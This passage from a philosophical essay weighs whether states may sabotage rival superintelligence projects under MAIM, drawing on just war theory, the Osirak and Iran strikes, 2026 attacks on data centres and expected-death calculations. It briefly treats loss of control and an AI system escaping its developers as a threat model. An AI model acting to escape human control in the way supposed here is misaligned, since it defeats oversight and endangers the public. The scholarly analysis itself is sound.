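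Building AI systems is not wrongful in itself. Virus laboratories and nuclear power stations also endanger people who haven't agreed to it, and nobody thinks this entitles every foreign government to bomb them. Building an AI system is wrongful only if the risk is large and out of proportion to the benefits, and the developers are in a position to know this. The evidence about AI is mixed. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar's conclusion, from the same year, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A developer might therefore reasonably think that the risk from its next system was small. That belief would be harder to defend if the developer had started a recursion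 with little human supervision and no reliable way to stop it.

A bid for dominance is different, because it harms other people only if the developer's leaders later decide to harm them. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have destroyed Soviet cities without fear of nuclear retaliation, yet few people would say that this alone entitled the Soviet Union to bomb American laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja might reply that a superintelligence would give its owner a far more complete and lasting advantage. That makes it more urgent to act early, but it does not show that the developer state has already done something wrong.

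A better reply is that having unchecked power over other people wrongs them even if one never uses it. Many political philosophers think that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and a state that a rival could destroy at will might be in a similar position. If so, it may be wrong to seek such power. But a deterrer that could wreck any foreign research it disliked would also have considerable unchecked power, so this argument supports sabotage only under rules that the deterrer doesn't control.

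The developer state therefore seems more clearly liable when it risks losing control than when it seeks dominance, but force is also less likely to be necessary in that case. A government does not want to lose control of its own AI, so evidence of the danger or help with safety might persuade it to stop. States that fear dominance are much harder to reassure. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. If these measures have a fair chance of working, neither danger justifies an attack until states have tried them.

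### When both states are racing

If building a superintelligence makes a state liable to have its project sabotaged, then a state that threatens such sabotage while building its own superintelligence is liable too. So either both states are permitted to strike each other's projects or neither is.

Rodin thinks that self-defence begins from equal rights, and that one party has to do something wrong before the other may use force. He imagines having an affair with a violently jealous man's wife. He sees the husband going through papers and knows that one of them is a letter revealing the affair. He is almost certain that the husband will try to kill him after reading it, but he is not allowed to shoot first, because so far the husband has only looked at papers.

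In reply to Gildea, Rodin raises what he calls the conspiracy paradox against the view that a state has already done something wrong if it has declared hostile aims and is preparing the means to achieve them. A state with a doctrine of preventive war has also declared that it may attack and is preparing to do so. If this is enough to make a state liable, its rival may attack it first. The rival's preparations are then justified, so the state no longer has a reason to attack the rival. MAIM is open to the same objection, since each deterrer announces that it may attack and develops the means.

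One answer is that preparing to stop a wrong is different from preparing to commit one. A police force that trains to storm buildings isn't threatening anybody who doesn't take hostages. Rodin rejects a version of this answer because two suspicious states escalate together, and each can plausibly see its own preparations as defensive. This objection is convincing when both states are racing. But if a deterrer has stopped its own project, has let inspectors confirm this, and threatens only rivals that go further than it did, outsiders can observe the difference between the two states, and the objection is less convincing.

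Defenders of MAIM could accept that each state may strike the other, since the regime is supposed to be mutual. Neither state could then complain when the other struck, and an American who accepted this would have to agree that China could rightly sabotage an American project in the same circumstances. A state that destroyed its rival's dangerous project but continued its own might also simply be helping itself win the race. It would not have protected the world from loss of control, and if it had struck out of fear of dominance, it would have made its own dominance more likely.

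Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to wage preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI and attacked a rival to stop it catching up could hardly call this self-defence, because the need to prevent such a monopoly is what is supposed to justify MAIM.

So a deterrer should at least accept for its own project the limit it enforces on others. This would keep it from relying on a principle that condemned the deterrer equally, though it would not prove that the rival was liable. A state with no advanced AI project would easily meet this condition, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that states with weak programmes, such as Russia, might be the most tempted to start a preventive war.

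### Osirak, China and Iran

Israel's raid on Osirak is the precedent most favourable to sabotage. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate, although it was illegal. Iraq said the reactor was for generating electricity, which was hard to believe of a country with such large oil reserves. An official Baghdad newspaper had said that Iran need not fear the reactor because Iraq intended to use it against "the Zionist enemy". Iraq had never signed an armistice after the 1948 war with Israel. The reactor was about to start operating, after which bombing it would have released radioactive material. McMahan writes that the raid caused no casualties because Israel chose a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, but other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the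 Charter.

An AI project might offer a similar last chance to act, but the other facts McMahan relies on are missing. The United States and China are not at war, and neither has announced it is building a superintelligence to use against the other. A data centre also has many plausible civilian uses, whereas McMahan thought Iraq's reactor had none.

A closer parallel comes from the early 1960s, when China was about to become a nuclear power and the Kennedy and Johnson administrations both considered attacking its nuclear installations. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against unprovoked, unilateral action and preferred to let China carry out its first test, which took place a month later. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recorded that the United States would look closely at striking the installations if it found itself fighting China for some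 other reason.

Bundy's reservation resembles a view that McMahan attributes to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. On this view, a state may not go to war only to prevent a distant danger, but once its enemy has committed a wrong that justifies war, it may also disarm the enemy to prevent future wrongs. McMahan once defended a similar view but later doubted it. Applied to AI, this reasoning would let a state already fighting a just war attack the aggressor's data centres, but it would not support an attack in peacetime.

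Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its obligations to nuclear inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. It later told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. In 2026 President Trump began another war with Iran. Rodin thinks there was no evidence that Iran had a nuclear weapon or was close to having one and was likely to use it. He also thinks the war was unnecessary because the United States could have kept to the earlier nuclear agreement, which had limited Iran's enrichment and provided for inspections.

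People who think the attacks were justified could still hesitate to apply the comparison to AI. Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, so its breaches might count as the lesser wrong that McMahan thinks can contribute to liability. No treaty forbids states from building a superintelligence, so a state developing one breaks no such promise, though it may be acting recklessly.

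### Enforcing an agreed ban

A treaty could change this. McMahan considers a case in which Iraq really had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, in violation of the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. He doubts that this breach alone would have justified a war, but thinks it might have made Iraq liable to preventive action, because the forbidden weapons would have been both evidence of a future attack and a means of carrying it out. A secret training run could have the same significance under a ban on superintelligence. The developer state would have broken a promise that other states relied on when they gave up their own projects, and hiding the run would be some evidence of its intentions.

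A ban would also remove much of the symmetry problem, because every member would accept the same limit and only a state that broke it would be liable. The breach would be the observable wrongful act that Rodin thinks is missing when two suspicious states arm against each other, though he might deny that breaking a promise about research begins an attack. Not every breach would justify force. A company that exceeded a computing limit through an accounting error would break the rule without endangering anybody.

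Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed a way to make preventive force more accountable. A state wanting to use it would have to make an agreement with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence, and submit to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found that the danger had not been real, the attacker would face penalties. States that had blocked a justified attack would also have to answer for it. Banta (2020), a critic, calls such proposals "cosmopolitan preventive war" because they try to give equal weight to everyone's rights, including those of people in the attacked state.

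An attack on an AI project would be hard to review afterwards. Inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion could establish that it had no stockpile of forbidden weapons. Inspectors at a ruined data centre might learn from its records whether the developers had started a recursion, but not whether the system would have escaped or what its owners would have done with it. The penalties would therefore have to depend on whether the attacker had good evidence at the time, which would be easier to judge if the attacker had shown that evidence to other states beforehand.

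The Security Council could lawfully authorise an attack, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so it would be unlikely to act against the states with the most advanced AI. Buchanan and Keohane's *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* examines arrangements to supplement the Council, in which a state agrees in advance that others may intervene on its territory under certain conditions. A treaty on superintelligence could include an agreement of this kind. A member that had agreed to let others disable any forbidden project would have much less ground for complaint if they disabled one of its own. Lawyers would probably still argue about whether a treaty can authorise force that the UN Charter prohibits.

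A state that never joined the treaty would have promised nothing. Other states could still argue that it was recklessly endangering everyone, and a widely accepted limit would make it harder for that state to plead ignorance. If it were neither reckless nor hostile, force could be justified only on the grounds that McMahan thinks might permit locking up the dangerous child. The attackers would be wronging people who had done nothing to deserve it, so they would need overwhelming evidence of disaster and would owe compensation afterwards.

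## Who would be harmed and whether the harm would be proportionate

Even if the developer state has made itself liable to force, so that the deterrer has a just cause, a particular strike could still be wrong. It would violate discrimination if it were aimed at people who are not legitimate targets, necessity if a milder method could replace it, and proportionality if its harm were out of scale with the good it could achieve.

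Discrimination depends on what the attacker is trying to do. One pilot might bomb an arms factory knowing the blast will kill people in the next street. Another might bomb the street itself to frighten the factory's workers into staying at home. Both may kill the same number of people, but the first would be glad if the street were empty, whereas the second's plan would fail. Just war theorists usually say that the second pilot intends the deaths and the first only foresees them. An attacker must not intend such deaths, but it is sometimes permissible to accept them as a side effect if he has tried to avoid them and they are not out of proportion to the good he does. Dworkin relied on much the same distinction when he compared his two missile devices.

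### Engineers, guards and neighbours

A missile that hits a data centre at night, when few people are there, is aimed at the computers, but one timed for the middle of the working day might be aimed at the engineers, since a rich state can replace chips sooner than it can replace its best researchers. Delaney's list of what China might do to stop an American project includes assassinating its researchers.

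The law of war protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether staff lose this protection by running a data centre that an army also uses. That question doesn't arise for an engineer who trains a model in peacetime, because there are no hostilities to take part in.

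On McMahan's account, an engineer might be morally liable to force if she knowingly helped to create a reckless danger. But if wrecking the computers would stop the project, killing her as well would be unnecessary. The deterrer would have a reason to aim at her only if the project could survive the loss of its machines but not the loss of its staff. Even then, the deterrer would need to know which engineers understood the danger, and a missile would also kill anyone in the room who did not.

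A guard who keeps thieves out of a data centre is in much the same position as a bank guard. If the developer state posts soldiers there instead, they become lawful targets once an armed conflict begins, even though they may know less about the project than anyone else on the site. People who live nearby have done nothing that could make them liable, so the deterrer can justify harming them only as a side effect.

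Building data centres in remote places would reduce that side effect, but it wouldn't protect everyone. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose includes cyberattacks and then physical attacks on the power plants that supply data centres. A power plant has its own workers and often supplies homes and hospitals too.

Even the mildest sabotage can wrong someone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that covert saboteurs might use "well-placed or extorted insiders" to tamper with a model or its training data. If a foreign agent threatens a technician's family to make him corrupt a training run, the plan depends on his fear. Extorting him does far less harm than bombing the building, but it deliberately uses an innocent person as a means, which the bombing might not do.

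### Data centres that serve the public

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. UNIDIR describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS said that efforts to put out the fires had caused further water damage (The National, 2026).

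Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military does use AWS, but The Intercept (2026) noted that nobody had established whether these sites had any military use. The Intercept also reported a threat against sites run by Microsoft, Google and other companies, under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

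Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres later in the year. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) describes a Russian attack on a district of Kyiv on 25 September that killed at least three people and injured seven. The attacks cut off internet access for 100,000 households. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the Russian technology company Yandex's six data centres. According to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), Kyiv called these strikes a response to Russia's.

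ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Ukraine also hit data centres serving Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and VKontakte, a social network. Banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and AI chatbots suffered lasting disruption, and arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone sessions. Yet the first Yandex strike, at Sasovo, injured nobody, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). An attack that injures nobody at a data centre can therefore still harm many people elsewhere.

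Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, such a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, explains that a data centre meets this test only if the particular site serves an army or is almost certain to do so in future. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough. An attacker who is in doubt must generally treat the site as civilian, and may not bomb it to find out what it does.

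These rules would apply to sabotage by missile even if the two states had been at peace, since the strike itself would start an armed conflict. They are poorly suited to MAIM. If spies had found orders to use a new system in a coming war, the data centre training it might qualify as a target. But a laboratory about to lose control of its system would not be contributing to military action, however dangerous it was. The law of war therefore restricts the deterrer more in the case where the developer state is more clearly liable.

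A commercial data centre may serve an army and a hospital at once. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that the law has no intermediate category for such "dual-use" buildings, so each is either a military objective or a civilian object. Lawyers disagree about whether someone attacking a data centre that is a military objective must count damage to the civilian servers inside. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a target and the attacker need not count this damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it.

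On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the building. If a strike would cut off medical services that patients depend on, the harm to those patients counts. If it would only stop people from checking their bank balances, the inconvenience doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. A moral judgement can be stricter and also count weeks without wages or access to a court, which are real harms that add up when millions of people suffer them.

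Just Security also notes that attackers are responsible only for effects they can foresee, and that outsiders can seldom find out which services a data centre hosts. This shouldn't excuse a deterrer that knows it lacks this information. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that a 2021 fire at one French data centre took down more than 3.6 million web pages. A government planning a strike on a large commercial site should expect to harm many people it can't identify.

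SMEX, a digital-rights group, thinks data centres should not be lawful targets. Its position would protect the public, but a developer state could exploit it by training a dangerous system in the building that stores hospital records. International law already requires states to take feasible precautions to keep military and civilian systems apart. A state that deliberately mixed them would share the blame for any harm to the patients, but the patients would still have a right not to be harmed.

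A threat against a site used only for training would be easier to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would let states tell such sites from data centres that only run consumer services. UNIDIR warns, though, that computing work can move across borders, so the right target might be in a neutral country.

### Whether sabotage would work

A strike that fails may kill as many people as one that succeeds, so the chance of success affects whether the strike is necessary and proportionate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that attacks on AI projects lack the near-certain effect of a nuclear strike. A state can rebuild a ruined data centre, move training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites, hide it, or put it underground. Better algorithms also reduce the need for any single large facility.

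They think the victim might also deter the sabotage. In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear policy review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (the critique of MAIM) objects more basically that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

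In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence, but they fear that missile attacks would be the only threat left once developers had hardened their projects. A developer might use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its software, and would probably tighten physical security as the stakes rose. They imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that a rival is secretly training its most advanced system there. They also doubt that sabotage could do more than slow AI progress, because it wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms and chips.

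If they are right about hardening, the case for sabotage gets weaker over time. Defenders of MAIM usually begin with a cyberattack that hurts nobody, but a well-protected project would be best able to resist that method. The deterrer would then be left with the method that kills people and is most likely to start a war.

The defenders' best answer is that hardening a data centre is much more difficult than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Its owners would struggle to cool it or add chips later, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

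They also set a lower standard for success. Sabotage only has to delay the rival's most dangerous work for some years while states agree on inspections, not end the project permanently. A delay that long could be very valuable if the states used the time.

The attacks of 2026 support one of the defenders' claims, that large data centres are easy to damage. ABC News reports that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting harm, and that most experts expected the Russian repairs to take months, if not years. The Sasovo site housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and one Russian activist said the strikes had set Russia far behind in AI. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that a Russian missile also destroyed a Ukrainian telecommunications company's data centre, which the company could not restore.

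However, this evidence comes from physical strikes, so we can infer little from it about whether cyberattacks would work. It also comes from states that were already at war, so the attackers did not have to worry about starting one. Antoniuk reports that Yandex moved work to its other facilities after the first strike, but was overwhelmed when it lost three centres in four days. The United States and China have far more computing power to fall back on than Russia does, so disabling their most advanced projects might require a much larger attack, unless those projects depended on one or two enormous sites.

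Necessity also requires a comparison with other methods. Just Security notes that, in the Red Cross's view, an attacker who could disable a site's military use with a cyber operation should do that instead of bombing it. Physical attacks can also be more or less destructive. Kahn quotes an expert who says that knocking out some of the cooling equipment can take a whole data centre offline. A deterrer might therefore be able to spare the halls where people work.

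A state could also steal the rival's model, as one reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests. Theft would narrow the rival's lead without hurting anyone, but it would be a poor remedy for loss of control, since two states would then have the dangerous system instead of one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict progress. Resilience might make an attack unnecessary if the state fears a rival's weapons, but it would help much less against a system that nobody could control.

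### Weighing the expected harm

Whether a strike is proportionate depends on how the harm it would do compares with the harm it would prevent, and both are uncertain. One way to compare them is to count expected deaths. In an invented example, an AI project has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. A strike would cut that chance to 0.9%, saving 10,000 expected lives, but would kill 50 people at the site. If nothing else could go wrong, it would save 200 expected lives for every person it killed.

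But the strike might also start a war that killed 100 million people. If the chance of this is 0.1%, the strike adds 100,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as it prevents, and is plainly disproportionate. If the chance is 0.005%, it adds 5,000. That brings the total to 5,050 expected deaths, about half as many as the strike prevents, so on these figures it is not disproportionate.

The result changes when the chance of war reaches about one in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of a nuclear crisis that precisely. An analyst who put it at one in 1,000 and another who put it at one in 20,000 might have read the same intelligence reports, and they would reach opposite conclusions. The limit also moves with the other figures, as these further illustrative cases show:

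| Chance that the project kills 10 million | Cut in that chance from sabotage | Expected lives saved | Chance of war above which the strike costs more lives than it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One tenth | 1,000 | About 1 in 105,000 |
| 1% | One tenth | 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | One half | 50,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | One tenth | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

No one knows which row is closest to the truth. Rendall and colleagues think it is very hard to predict how such advanced AI would affect relations between states, because both the technology and societies' responses to it are uncertain. They doubt that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, but they think a state might risk nuclear war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

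It is even unclear whether sabotage would raise or lower the risk of war. The calculation should include only the war risk that sabotage adds, and an AI race could also lead to war without any sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. If a race had a 0.2% chance of causing the war in the example and sabotage reduced this to 0.1%, the strike would prevent another 100,000 expected deaths instead of causing them.

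Adding up expected deaths also treats a death the deterrer causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent, but many philosophers think that killing is harder to justify than failing to save. Counting each of the 50 deaths at the site as ten would hardly affect the result, but doing the same for the 5,000 war deaths would raise their total to 50,000 and make the strike disproportionate. If the developer state started the war, it would be at least partly responsible for those deaths. But the deterrer would have foreseen that response, and most of the people killed would have had no say in either government's decision.

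The calculation gives stranger results as the stakes rise. Suppose the project might kill all eight billion people alive. A 1% chance of this amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so cutting the chance by a tenth would save eight million expected lives. The deterrer could destroy a city of five million people, or accept a 7% chance of the war, and still reduce the expected number of deaths. Murdering one researcher would seem justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, since that would save eight expected lives. The developer state could use the same method to defend its project, by claiming a tiny chance that the finished system would prevent extinction from another cause.

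The principle of discrimination rules out the murder and the destruction of the city, because the deaths would be the means to the plan's goal. That is enough for an absolutist, but it may not be for someone who allows exceptions to avert a catastrophe, since almost any act might have some minute chance of averting one. The principle also doesn't settle how to treat deaths that a strike would cause as a side effect.

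The law of war weighs civilian harm only against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. A similar moral rule would require the deterrer to have specific evidence that the targeted project was dangerous and that striking it would remove a substantial part of the danger. This rule would sometimes forbid a strike that would have saved many lives, but without it a government could justify any strike by imagining a large enough disaster.

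Hendrycks and Khoja write that a threat of sabotage can be "proportionate and justifiable" when a rival is bidding for complete power. Their claim is easiest to accept for a cyberattack that spoils a training run, hurts nobody and is unlikely to provoke retaliation, because even a modest delay might outweigh so little harm. To justify a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state, the deterrer would have to show not only that the rival was seeking complete power, but also that the strike was likely to stop the project and very unlikely to start a war.

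## Threats that go beyond what is justified and the risk of a wrongful strike

Nuclear strategists also considered threats against remote facilities. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan grants that a limited nuclear strike on an isolated military installation might respect discrimination and proportionality, since the attacker would not be trying to kill non-combatants and might reasonably expect the strike to bring a conflict to an acceptable end. But he thinks that in virtually every realistic case, a limited threat is credible because the strike might escalate. He therefore assumes that whatever a state has to threaten to deter an adversary would be wrong to carry out, either because of the people it would kill directly or because of the wider war it might start.

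A threat against a data centre can depend on escalation in two ways. The deterrer may plan to do something worse if the first strike fails, such as wrecking the developer state's electricity grid. If that would be wrong, the deterrer already has a wrongful intention, even if it can justify the strike on the data centre. Or the deterrer may plan nothing further, but its rival may fear that a missile strike would set off a war that neither government wanted. The Wrongful Intentions Principle does not rule out merely benefiting from this fear, because the deterrer does not intend the war.

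One test of whether a threat depends on a worse one is whether it would still work if the rival knew that the deterrer would attack nothing beyond the data centre. Suppose, using invented figures, that finishing the project is worth 100 to the rival, that sabotage has a 40% chance of stopping it, and that the rival expects to lose 20 from the damage. Continuing is then worth 60 − 20 = 40, so the rival continues. Now the deterrer adds a threat to attack the rival's industry, which would cause a loss of 150. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance of this, the value of continuing falls by 45, to −5, and it stops. Even if the sabotage would be justified, threatening it deters the rival only when combined with the threat to industry.

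MIRI expects MAIM to need some added threat of punishment. But it notes that strategists often consider credible threats of denial more stable than threats of punishment, so a deterrer that added punishment to strengthen its threat would also make it more dangerous.

### The worse threat in the background

Kavka and Kenny had a similar suspicion about Lewis's claim that a state can deter by intending only a rightful counterattack. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis reports their suggestion that there must be a paradoxical threat behind the innocent one. A state might plan only useful, limited strikes at the lower levels of nuclear escalation, but it would presumably still intend to answer an all-out attack on its cities with an all-out attack of its own, which would be pure vengeance. Fear of that final exchange might be all that kept a war limited.

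Lewis agrees that an all-out reply could not be right, but he hopes and believes that the United States does not intend one. A commander under attack could not tell that the enemy had fired everything, so he would launch his counterattack hoping it would do some good, even if it did none. American war plans did include "massive attack options", but Lewis supposes that planners produce too many options because their superiors prefer that to too few. He adds that a plan nobody means to follow can still frighten an enemy. If the government did intend useless vengeance, he would call the intention wrong but not paradoxical. A useful counterattack would be dreadful enough to deter, so intending useless vengeance would be needlessly dangerous.

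The United States had the means and the plans for an all-out attack, so by Kavka's test it intended one if it would probably have carried out those plans. Lewis must therefore be predicting that officers who had just lost their own cities would launch only the strikes that still served a purpose, which is a lot to expect of them.

His reply is also harder to use in defence of MAIM. Lewis's commander is excused partly by ignorance, but a government escalating its sabotage might know much more. If it had bombed a data centre, seen the project resume elsewhere, and then chosen to black out a city that had no part in the project, it could hardly claim that it hoped to hit something useful.

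MAIM also relies on a nuclear threat, even if the deterrer never plans to go beyond sabotage. An American government that bombed a Chinese data centre would be counting on its nuclear arsenal to keep China from replying with a devastating attack, and a Chinese government that bombed an American one would count on its own. Each arsenal would serve the same purpose as McNamara's reserve. Both states would have these arsenals anyway, so adopting MAIM need not create a new wrongful intention. But a defender of MAIM can't claim that it replaces a threat to cities with a threat to machines, because the threat to machines would be far more reckless without the threat to cities.

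### Threatening more than one may do

A deterrer that admits attacking a power grid would be wrong can still ask whether it is allowed to threaten the attack. Finkelstein and Katz, in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, discuss this question using the example of a homeowner who catches a thief with his television. They assume that he may not shoot someone merely to protect property. They think he may certainly bluff, since a bluff that makes the thief drop the television hurts nobody. The difficult case is a homeowner who threatens to shoot and intends to do it.

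Finkelstein and Katz attribute to Kenny, among others, what they call the Backward Induction View, that whether a sincere threat is permissible depends on whether the act is. They find this too strict, because threatening to kill is different from killing, and an effective threat may be the gentlest way to prevent a crime. But once they allow the sincere threat, they find it hard to rule out more than threats. If an owner may threaten to shoot thieves, perhaps he may install a spring gun that fires automatically at those who have had clear warning. They borrow an argument for this from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. An owner may hide his valuables on a dangerous mountain top, and he need not move them when a thief announces that he will reach them or die trying. It isn't obvious why guarding them with a publicised gun is worse, and if the gun may shoot the thief, it is hard to see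 why the owner may not pull the trigger himself.

These steps take the owner from being forbidden to shoot to being allowed to, merely because he first threatened to do so. Finkelstein and Katz suspect a mistake, but they find no step they can convincingly reject. They think an owner who resolves to shoot and refuses to reconsider is much like a spring gun. They conclude that an otherwise impermissible act may become permissible as part of a justified plan, provided that the threat and its enforcement together are proportionate to what they protect. This condition rules out threatening a nuclear strike to keep trespassers off a lawn. But they suggest that a massive attack that would be wrong as a first strike might be permissible as retaliation after a justified threat had failed. If so, nuclear deterrence would not meet Kavka's wrongness condition, and the paradox would disappear without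 anyone having to choose a better target.

Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, would reject the inference from automatic devices to threats made by people. Someone who installs an automatic device has to justify only the installation. Someone who makes a threat may later have to carry it out, and that second action needs its own justification. Farrell imagines being alone on a desert island with a man who may try to kill him. He threatens to kill the man if he tries, but the man tries anyway and fails. Farrell then has conclusive evidence that the man has had a complete change of heart and will never attack anyone again. The threat was justified, but killing the man now would protect nobody.

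Farrell does allow enforcement that has some future benefit. Suppose that locking up an attacker for six months would make his victim as safe as before the attack, but the victim had threatened two years, the term needed to deter another attack. Farrell thinks the victim may impose the two years, because otherwise his threats would lose their credibility and he would be exposed to further harm. The attacker might object that the victim's credibility is at stake only because the victim chose to make the threat. Farrell replies that if upright people could never enforce their threats, nobody would believe those threats after the first one was ignored. He thinks that when either innocent people or those who would wrong them must face a greater risk, one may put it on the wrongdoers, as long as they have had warning.

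Two limits in Farrell's argument matter for sabotage. The threatener may go only as far as he could in direct self-defence, and he may threaten only the wrongdoer. Farrell's principles do not permit threats against people whose welfare the wrongdoer cares about, though he leaves open whether some other argument might. A deterrer could therefore threaten to destroy a laboratory that it would be entitled to destroy in self-defence, but these principles would not let it threaten to freeze a city in winter to pressure a government that controls the laboratory and cares about the city's residents.

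Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, looks for a justification in practices such as the police use of deadly force against fleeing suspects. Shooting a suspect just to stop him from running away would be excessive, yet the law has sometimes allowed it once he has ignored a warning. She doesn't justify this as a way to deter other suspects from running, since that would use the man who was shot as an example. Instead she considers whether a person may carry out a threat because the plan of making and enforcing it was justified as a whole. She rules out automatic devices, which avoid the question by combining the threat and its enforcement in a single choice. She also rules out bluffing, because the public would eventually see through empty threats made on a large scale.

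The whole-plan argument is strongest when the person who suffers is the person who ignored the warning. The thief could have put down the television, and Alexander's climber could have stayed off the mountain. But families who depend on a power station cannot prevent an attack on it, because they do not control the AI project that the attacker wants ended. Finkelstein and Katz leave out this difference when they extend their conclusion to massive retaliation in war, and the extension seems unjustified without a further argument about the civilians.

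Bluffing about the worse attack is more defensible. Lewis thinks a state can threaten more than it intends, since the enemy can't know exactly what the state intends or what it would do when angry. A bluff would avoid the wrongful intention, but the threat would still be illegal by the International Court of Justice's reasoning. It would also be dangerous, because a rival threatened with the destruction of its industry might mistake a small cyberattack for the start of that campaign and respond accordingly.

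### McMahan's case against judging by intentions

McMahan thinks that arguments about what a deterrer intends have distracted opponents of nuclear weapons from a better objection. He believes there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but he does not count what he calls the Deontologist's Argument among them. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, apart from their consequences. The argument applies the Wrongful Intentions Principle to nuclear weapons and concludes that deterrence is wrong because a credible deterrent requires the intention to use them.

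McMahan asks whether the prohibition on the intention is absolute. If it isn't, a defender of deterrence can admit that the intention is bad but argue that keeping the peace justifies it. The argument is then inconclusive until someone compares the consequences. If the prohibition is absolute, no consequences can excuse the intention, but McMahan thinks this leads to an absurd result. He measures how wrong it is to break a duty by what would excuse breaking it. Murder, for example, is worse than lying, and it takes much more to excuse it. Nothing excuses breaking an absolute prohibition, so all violations of absolute prohibitions must be equally wrong. It follows that a state that keeps the peace for decades by intending to retaliate acts as wrongly as one that destroys cities.

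An absolutist might reply that two acts can be equally wrong without being equally bad, as murdering a hundred people is worse than murdering one. McMahan accepts the distinction but says the argument still treats deterrence and nuclear war as intrinsically morally equivalent. He doubts that even the argument's supporters believe this. The American Catholic bishops condemned the intention to kill the innocent but gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance", which they would never have given to burning cities. The philosopher Barrie Paskins recommended deep cuts in the West's weapons instead of immediate disarmament, and compared the West to a man who could not abruptly end an adulterous affair because his mistress might kill herself.

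Some absolutists are inconsistent, but that does not refute absolutism. A stricter absolutist could demand immediate disarmament, and could also deny that the absence of exceptions to a prohibition shows how wrong it is to break it. McMahan makes a stronger argument with two imaginary cases that separate the intention to do wrong from the risk of doing it.

The first case concerns two small nuclear powers that face the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate. They believe that retaliation would be wrong, but they know that they might retaliate anyway under the pressure of an attack. The enemy senses their hesitation, so it is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria. McMahan stipulates that, as a result, Incertia is also more likely to use its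 weapons.

Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and a 90% chance of retaliating if it is. Its chance of using its weapons is then 0.9%. If Incertia has a 10% chance of being attacked and a 40% chance of retaliating, its chance of using them is 4%. The Deontologist's Argument counts against Sinceria but not Incertia, even though Incertia is more than four times as likely to commit the massacre.

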